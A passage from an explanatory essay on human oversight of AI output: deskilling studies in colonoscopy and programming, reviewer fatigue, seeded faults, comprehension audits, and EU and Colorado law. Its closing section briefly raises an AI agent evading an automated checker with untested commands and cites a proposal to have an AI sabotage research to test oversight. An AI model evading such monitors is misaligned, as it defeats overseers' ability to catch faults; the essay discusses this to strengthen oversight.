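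Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload might explain the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Most of the fall came from five doctors whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, and unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway. The rate for the other fourteen went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance.

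Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Three months of reduced practice seems too short to erode their skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when an AI was helping, which suggests they may get used to waiting for its marks.

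A later Norwegian trial found no such fall. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable:

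| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Of the six experienced Norwegian doctors, three did better and three did worse once they no longer had the AI. The trial still can't rule out a fall of about five points in this group.

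The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the fall among the Polish doctors was real but temporary. That would be more consistent with a habit of relying on the AI than with a lasting loss of skill.

But a Japanese study found no decline even while doctors were using AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the AI arrived continued to do so in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some skill loss.

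These studies provide only weak evidence that experts lose skill. They are also a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because all the doctors kept doing examinations themselves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing any. That lawyer gives up far more practice than the doctors did.

### Do beginners fail to gain it?

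Beginners have little skill to lose, but they may never acquire it. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol named this "never-skilling" and distinguished it from "mis-skilling", in which people learn an AI's mistakes. Experts can also be beginners when they meet an unfamiliar kind of case.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

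The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%), and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which reviewers have to do. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

The way people used the AI seemed to make a large difference:

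| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it does not show what anyone remembered a month later.

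*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. They asked more often when help cost them less. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, though people who were learning slowly may also have been more likely to ask.

Some people seem to learn well with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in how they practised. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower progress among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, a shift towards AI-like practice went with better results when AI was not available. The study's explanation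 is that some people use AI to practise better while others use it to avoid practising, and that qualifying for the contests screens out the second group. An employer who sees only work done with AI cannot tell which group a worker belongs to.

The evidence that AI can train doctors is weaker. The less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, their rate was no better than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. About 17 months had passed by then, and one might have expected them to improve with experience alone. Without a comparison group that never used AI, nobody can tell whether the AI held them back or they had already stopped improving. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an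 initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained without it, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

### Skills that stop mattering

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argued that doctors may practise less of what an AI does reliably and focus on other tasks, such as making sure they see the whole bowel. They compared this "skill reallocation" to the effects of calculators and autopilots, and thought it unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

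The Polish figures give this idea little support. If the doctors had used their spare attention well, they should have found more adenomas with AI, but they found them in 28.4% of patients before AI and 25.3% with it. That difference could be due to chance, and the doctors may have improved at something the study did not measure. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues said their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

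The comparison with calculators is reasonable for tools that nobody has to check. People can forget long division because calculators don't get it wrong. Programmers who work with AI may also have little reason to remember the exact syntax of a command. Skill loss becomes dangerous when an AI is good enough that people stop practising but still makes mistakes that only a practised person would notice.

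### Can reviewing teach people to review?

Reviewing is also a form of practice, and a junior consultant who reads a hundred AI reports may learn a lot about reports. Bainbridge's account suggests that this depends on whether reviewers find out if their approvals were right. A programmer may find out within minutes, when the program crashes, while the consultant who approves the second bolt factory may never find out.

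Reviewers also have fewer faults to learn from as the AI improves, just as operators of a reliable plant get less practice. Supervising AI does not necessarily teach people to catch its errors, since experience with AI agents made no detectable difference in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The two people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who questioned the AI's code until they understood it learned a great deal, but few people would take the time to do that in a job that pays by the number of approvals.

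### The supply of future reviewers

A shortage of reviewers could take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members with forty-year careers, and 25 people join and 25 retire each year. If a person needs ten years of doing the work before they can review it well, 750 members are qualified. Now suppose AI takes over the work that newcomers used to do, but everyone who has already joined still completes their ten years.

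| Years after the change | Qualified reviewers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 750 |
| 10 | 750 |
| 20 | 500 |
| 30 | 250 |
| 40 | 0 |

For ten years nothing seems wrong. If employers notice the shortage in year 15, when 625 reviewers are left, and start giving newcomers real work again, the first of them will qualify in year 25, when only 375 reviewers will remain.

The example is too pessimistic in assuming that reviewing teaches nothing and that AI takes over all of the beginners' work. But it leaves out skill loss among the experts. The need for reviewers could fall if AI learns to do the checking, or rise if people use AI to produce far more work.

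Employers may not notice the problem early, because the figures they collect describe work done by people who already have the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap". Records of AI use can cover millions of tasks but do not show whether a junior employee could have done any of them alone. Experiments can test that, but only on small groups. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

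Workers' own reports cannot establish whether their skills have declined. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a survey in which 64.2% of software developers named skill degradation as a problem with AI tools, but the survey did not measure their ability. Experiments are also difficult to run. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, which suggests that employers may have trouble getting beginners to practise without it.

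Employers also have a reason to leave training to someone else. If a consultancy pays juniors to practise by writing reports that an AI could write in minutes, a competitor can hire them once they are good. Freelancers have no employer to pay for their practice. Rajpal points out that programmers on a company's staff can develop their judgement through code reviews with colleagues and company-funded training, while freelancers who do the same checking get far less of either.

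## Ways of organising review so that faults are caught

Toyota divided car assembly about as finely as Ford had, but its assembly workers checked for faults as they worked, rather than leaving this to inspectors at the end of the line. If people can check carefully while repeating a one-minute job all day, then whether human review of AI becomes careless, as the argument from Ford's factories predicts, depends partly on how organisations design the reviewer's job.

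### Toyota's cord and the NUMMI plant

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind Toyota's production system, thought that end-of-line inspection led workers to pass faults along. Only a manager could stop an ordinary line, so a worker who noticed a loose part let it go and others built over it. Toyota asked workers to check their own work and the work that reached them, and hung a cord above every station for calling a team leader. If the worker and team leader could not fix the problem before the car left the station, the line stopped. The team then traced the fault to its cause.

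The best-known American test took place in Fremont, California, where General Motors had closed a plant in 1982. GM and Toyota reopened it two years later as New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI. Toyota ran it, mostly with people who had worked there for GM. Womack, Jones and Roos, in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), compared it with a typical GM plant and one of Toyota's in Japan:

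| Plant | Hours of labour per car | Assembly defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| GM Framingham, 1986 | 31 | 135 |
| NUMMI, 1987 | 19 | 45 |
| Toyota Takaoka, 1986 | 16 | 45 |

Adler, who had doubted that deskilling was a lasting trend, also studied NUMMI. In *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993), he reported that absenteeism had fallen from 20–25% under GM to 3–4%. NUMMI kept the division of labour but weakened the separation of planning from execution. The jobs were still short and repetitive, and workers followed a detailed written standard for each one, but they timed the jobs and wrote the standards themselves, tasks that Taylor had reserved for engineers.

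The cord alone does not explain the plant's improvement. Toyota also brought a proven car (a version of the Corolla), better parts and a promise to avoid layoffs, and the workers had already seen the plant close once.

Critics thought the system was mainly a way to make people work faster under stricter control. In *Choosing Sides* (1988), Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter called it "management by stress" and argued that managers treated a line that never stopped as a sign of spare labour, then removed workers or sped up the line until problems appeared. By a widely repeated estimate, NUMMI's workers were busy for about 57 seconds of every minute, compared with about 45 in an ordinary GM plant. In 1993 California's workplace safety agency cited NUMMI for neglecting ergonomics when it introduced a new model.

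These criticisms are consistent with the low defect rate, but they affect whether anyone would dare to pull the cord. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, similarly says that people can overrule an AI system only if they don't fear how their employer will respond. It describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from a fair AI system and some with advice from an unfair one. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

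Toyota's method only partly applies to checking AI output. A worker who fits a door knows how it should feel when it closes, but the person who approves an AI's report didn't write it, so they may lack that kind of knowledge. The nearest equivalent is to have whoever uses the output next check it, because they will have to deal with any fault they let through. Software projects do this when their maintainers review changes.

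### Larger units and sorting by stakes

An organisation can ask reviewers to make fewer, larger decisions, for example by approving a plan instead of each command. A larger share of decisions then contain a fault. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a task takes 16 commands, about one task in 63 contains a dangerous command. The reviewer also sees how the steps fit together, but has more to check in each decision.

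There is little evidence that reviewing larger units of work catches more faults. Claude Code users reject far more plans than commands, but nobody knows whether they reject the right ones. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote general policies stopped less overreach than people who approved each action. A proper test would plant the same faults in commands, plans and finished work, and compare the share that reviewers catch in each.

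Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility lets people save their attention for those that could do lasting harm. Suppose reading an action carefully takes a minute and catches half of all faults. If a fault takes 20 minutes to undo, reading saves time only when more than one action in ten is faulty. If a fault destroys 500 hours of work, reading saves time when more than one action in 15,000 is faulty.

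Most of the programmers in Salerno and colleagues' survey already looked harder at requests to write or delete files, so reserving human review for dangerous actions suits how people behave. The weakness is that someone or something must first identify those actions, and any dangerous action mistaken for a harmless one gets no review. Backups help with some kinds of harm because they make a deletion reversible whether or not anyone noticed it, but they can't recall a confidential report that an agent has published.

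Reviewing a sample is a kind of sorting that takes less work. TechDispatch recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure, but warns that people usually review a sample after the decisions have taken effect. Sampling also doesn't help someone wrongly refused a benefit if their case isn't in the sample.

### Limits on volume

A limit on volume protects the time available for each item. *Flow-by-Flow* states the condition as

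*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the reviewer's time that each one needs, and *C* is the time reviewers have. The paper cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. More experience should have made them better at the job, so the lost time is a plausible cause.

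Hiring more reviewers raises *C*, but a load that grows at a compound rate soon catches up. If the load grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which it exceeds *C* by 2.6 years. Cutting the growth rate to 15% would nearly double the time left before that point. The load can also grow suddenly. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the jump to AI drafting.

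The paper proposes a cap on the load that reviewers accept. An office would estimate the load from things it can count, such as pages and patent claims, because judging the content would take up reviewers' time. Applicants who exceeded the cap might have to wait longer. In a simulation, the cap postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. But the inputs were assumptions, and in most runs the advantage disappeared if the cap's effect faded within about six years.

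Unlike a patent office, which has to take what applicants send, a company that reviews its own AI agents can run fewer of them. Production then waits for the check, as it did at Toyota. The drawback is that less work gets done. A limit on the number of agents also guarantees reviewers enough time to check the work properly, but they may spend that time on something else.

### Breaks, rotation and practice

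Breaks have better experimental support than most of these measures. In Mackworth's laboratory, regular rest prevented the decline in attention, though his volunteers were watching a dial rather than reviewing an AI's work. Breaks can restore only the attention that people had at the start, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Rotation moves people to a different task before they lose interest. TechDispatch supports rotating overseers because people who stay too long may come to share the interests of the organisation they oversee. But rotation could make some faults harder to find. The AI in the heart-sound study got worse over 40 recordings, and even physicians who heard all of them seldom noticed. If a new physician had taken over after every ten recordings, none would have had the chance to notice the decline.

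Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer is meant to stop the answer from influencing them. TechDispatch suggests that auditors examine whether this works better, and notes that some radiology departments encourage it. Yet the physicians in the heart-sound study who judged first did no better than the others. It also takes more time, because reviewers must do the work themselves as well as review the AI's. It suits decisions with a short answer, such as whether a scan is normal. Writing a 40-page report to check another is impractical, but a partner could first list the questions that a good report would have to answer.

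Judging first at least gives people practice. Airlines have worried about people losing practice for longer than most employers. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not recognise that the plane had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. TechDispatch blames the pilots' reliance on automation and their lack of training for flying without it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often.

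For AI review, the case for regular practice without AI rests mainly on Bainbridge's reasoning. The doctors in the colonoscopy studies continued to do examinations themselves and mostly kept their detection rates. This is encouraging but doesn't show how much practice is enough. An organisation could find out by having reviewers do a random tenth of their cases without AI and tracking the results. Training can also include examples of the system's failures. TechDispatch cites research in which people who had experienced such failures showed less automation bias.

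### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is a known error that an organisation places among real items to test whether reviewers catch it. Airports have done this for years with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener responds, the software confirms that the threat was fictional; otherwise, it reports the miss. TechDispatch recommends the technique for overseers of AI because it keeps them alert and gives them feedback, but provides no detection rates to show how well it works.

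Laboratory evidence supports giving feedback. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback worked. Afterwards people kept a better criterion for reporting a target, even when targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped.

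Seeds can lead a reviewer to reject more sound items, and signal detection theory can estimate how many. Suppose a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 checks 1,000 items, ten of them faulty, and treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold for rejecting items gives a hit rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 1.6%. Adding 42 seeds raises the share of faulty items to 5%. If the reviewer adjusts to that share, the hit rate rises to 75% and the false alarm rate to 9.3%. The reviewer catches three more real faults and wrongly rejects about 77 more sound items. This is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 25 times as bad as a false alarm, unless the practice also makes the reviewer better at telling faulty items from sound ones.

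Seeds are more clearly useful for measurement, because the organisation knows exactly how many faults there were. Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 100. The estimated hit rate is 14%, and its standard error is

√(0.14 × 0.86 / 100) ≈ 0.035.

The true rate probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so between about 7% and 21%. This range is narrow enough to show that the review is poor, but too wide to show whether a new measure has helped. If the reviewers caught 20 of the next 100 seeds, the improvement could easily be due to chance. The organisation would need about 600 seeds before the change and 600 after it to be likely to detect a rise from 14% to 20%.

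The same figure gives an estimate of how many real faults the reviewers missed. If they also found seven real faults, and seven is 14% of the total, there were about 50 and they missed about 43. This assumes that real faults are as hard to find as the seeds. If the seeds were easier to find, the reviewers might have caught only 5% of the real faults, in which case there were about 140 and they missed about 133.

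Planted faults that are easy to spot make review look better than it is. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands, so its testers might have caught even fewer subtle ones. Reviewers can also learn to recognise planted faults, for instance because one person wrote them all in the same style. The hit rate then rises even though reviewers catch no more of the real faults. Planted faults based on ones that reached customers are more realistic, but they leave out faults that nobody has discovered.

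An organisation must also be able to remove the errors it plants. A fictional gun in an X-ray image can't hurt anyone, but a false figure in a report could reach the client if the reviewer misses it and the organisation forgets to take it out.

### Comprehension audits

A seeded fault shows whether a reviewer caught one particular error. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing whether people at companies that develop advanced AI understand the AI-written work they approve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Anthropic classes 26% of its research and development as work that its model leads while a person supervises and approves the results.

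An audit would proceed like the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Auditors with expert knowledge pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and study it without telling the people responsible.
2. They call a meeting at notice too short for anyone to learn the work from scratch.
3. For up to about ninety minutes, the people responsible explain the design, the reasons for it, how it can fail and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display things but not to answer.
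4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until someone understands it. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

Each important aspect needs only one person who understands it thoroughly, and nobody has to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field knows. A failure should not count against anyone in a performance review, much as Toyota's workers had to feel safe pulling the cord to stop the line.

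If a share *f* of the work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would. A single failure is weak evidence of how common failures are, because 17 audits would still have a 58% chance of finding at least one if only 5% of the work would fail.

No company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, so the prospect of an audit might improve review even when no audit takes place. Bodkin and colleagues also found that human reviewers of leading open-source AI projects now write fewer comments per line of code. That could mean reviewers understand less, or only that they comment less.

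Understanding the work is different from catching faults in it, so a programmer who can explain every design decision may still approve a file with a wrong digit. Seeded faults would reveal such a lapse, but an audit of the programmer's understanding would not. An audit can, however, expose gaps in understanding that no one thought to test with a seeded fault.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to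 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act sets few rules for how the reviewer's job is designed. It does not limit how many cases a person may review in an hour or require anyone to measure how many faults reviewers catch. It does require two people to separately confirm most identifications made by remote face recognition and similar systems before anyone acts on them.

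Competence and authority may not be enough for reviewers to catch faults. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian system known as Robodebt compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices, which staff were supposed to review. According to TechDispatch, the staff understood the system well enough to overrule it and in theory had the power to do so, but many processed the notices without proper review because managers set targets for volume. The paper recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time, audit how they work and have a second person check critical decisions. These recommendations are advice, and the paper expressly offers no legal interpretation.

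Legislators can regulate how checking jobs are designed. The EU's aviation security rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing and then require at least ten minutes away from the images.

Colorado has come closer to this for AI. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and similar matters. A person who receives an unfavourable decision can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. But the organisation must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

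Such a review can correct only wrongful rejections, because a rejected applicant may ask for it but nobody appeals against a job offer or a loan that they should not have received. A reviewer who looks at only one applicant's case also cannot see that the system marks down a whole group.

The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026. Staney (2026) explains to recruiters in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the state will presume an AI score influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or during the decision. An employer who disputes this needs evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A manager who interviewed every candidate and kept records could probably show this, but one who hired the top name on the AI's list could not.

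This is the closest any of these laws comes to addressing how much time a reviewer has for each case. But an employer needs the evidence only to show that the law does not cover a decision. It can instead accept that the law applies, send the required notices and leave its recruiters as rushed as before. California's rules, which start on the same day, work similarly. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

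Colorado's rules also give an employer credit for having sometimes decided against the AI's output. Disagreement is easy to record but proves little, because a recruiter who overruled the AI at random would produce the same evidence as one who overruled it when it was wrong. Planting known faults in the AI's output would distinguish the two, but neither state's test includes this.

An applicant who asks for human review should get it within 45 days, and the reviewer may not use AI. Staney notes, however, that the rules are not yet final and that a court has suspended enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, xAI can amend its complaint after the rules are finally adopted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on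 behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply, and complained that the state had published no estimate of the costs.

### Replacing the human check

If people catch few faults even in a well-designed job, an organisation may do better to give the check to a machine. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the planted commands, compared with 14% for the testers, and fatigue does not affect it. Some AI developers think they have little choice but to do this. Bodkin and colleagues quote the pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon, who wrote that people were still reading the code about a generation of models ago, but that another copy of the model now has to read it for them.

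*Flow-by-Flow* replies that a checker that is sometimes wrong also needs checking. A person who remains accountable and approves whatever an untested checker has passed has certified work that nobody reviewed.

This is true of an untested checker, but testing one takes far less work than reviewing everything it passes. From Anthropic's test with 1,053 planted commands, we can estimate that the check catches between about 87% and 91% of commands of that kind. Measuring each of a hundred reviewers as precisely would take more than 100,000 planted commands, and a reviewer's rate may change during the day. Halsey's workshop solved the same problem by keeping one set of gauges only for checking the others.

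The test is valid only while the faults stay the same. A new agent may make mistakes that the old one did not, and a checker built on a similar model may miss them because it has the same weaknesses. Kohli's nine AI judges, for example, made many of the same errors. An agent trying to evade the checker could also look for commands unlike any in the test. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to test for this danger, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its oversight systems detect the sabotage.

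Someone must still decide which commands belong in the test and which are dangerous. Most programmers could do this for a command that deletes a database, but a report that recommends a second bolt factory would require people who can recognise bad advice without the checker's help. An organisation might need only a few such people, but their mistakes would affect every report that the checker passed.
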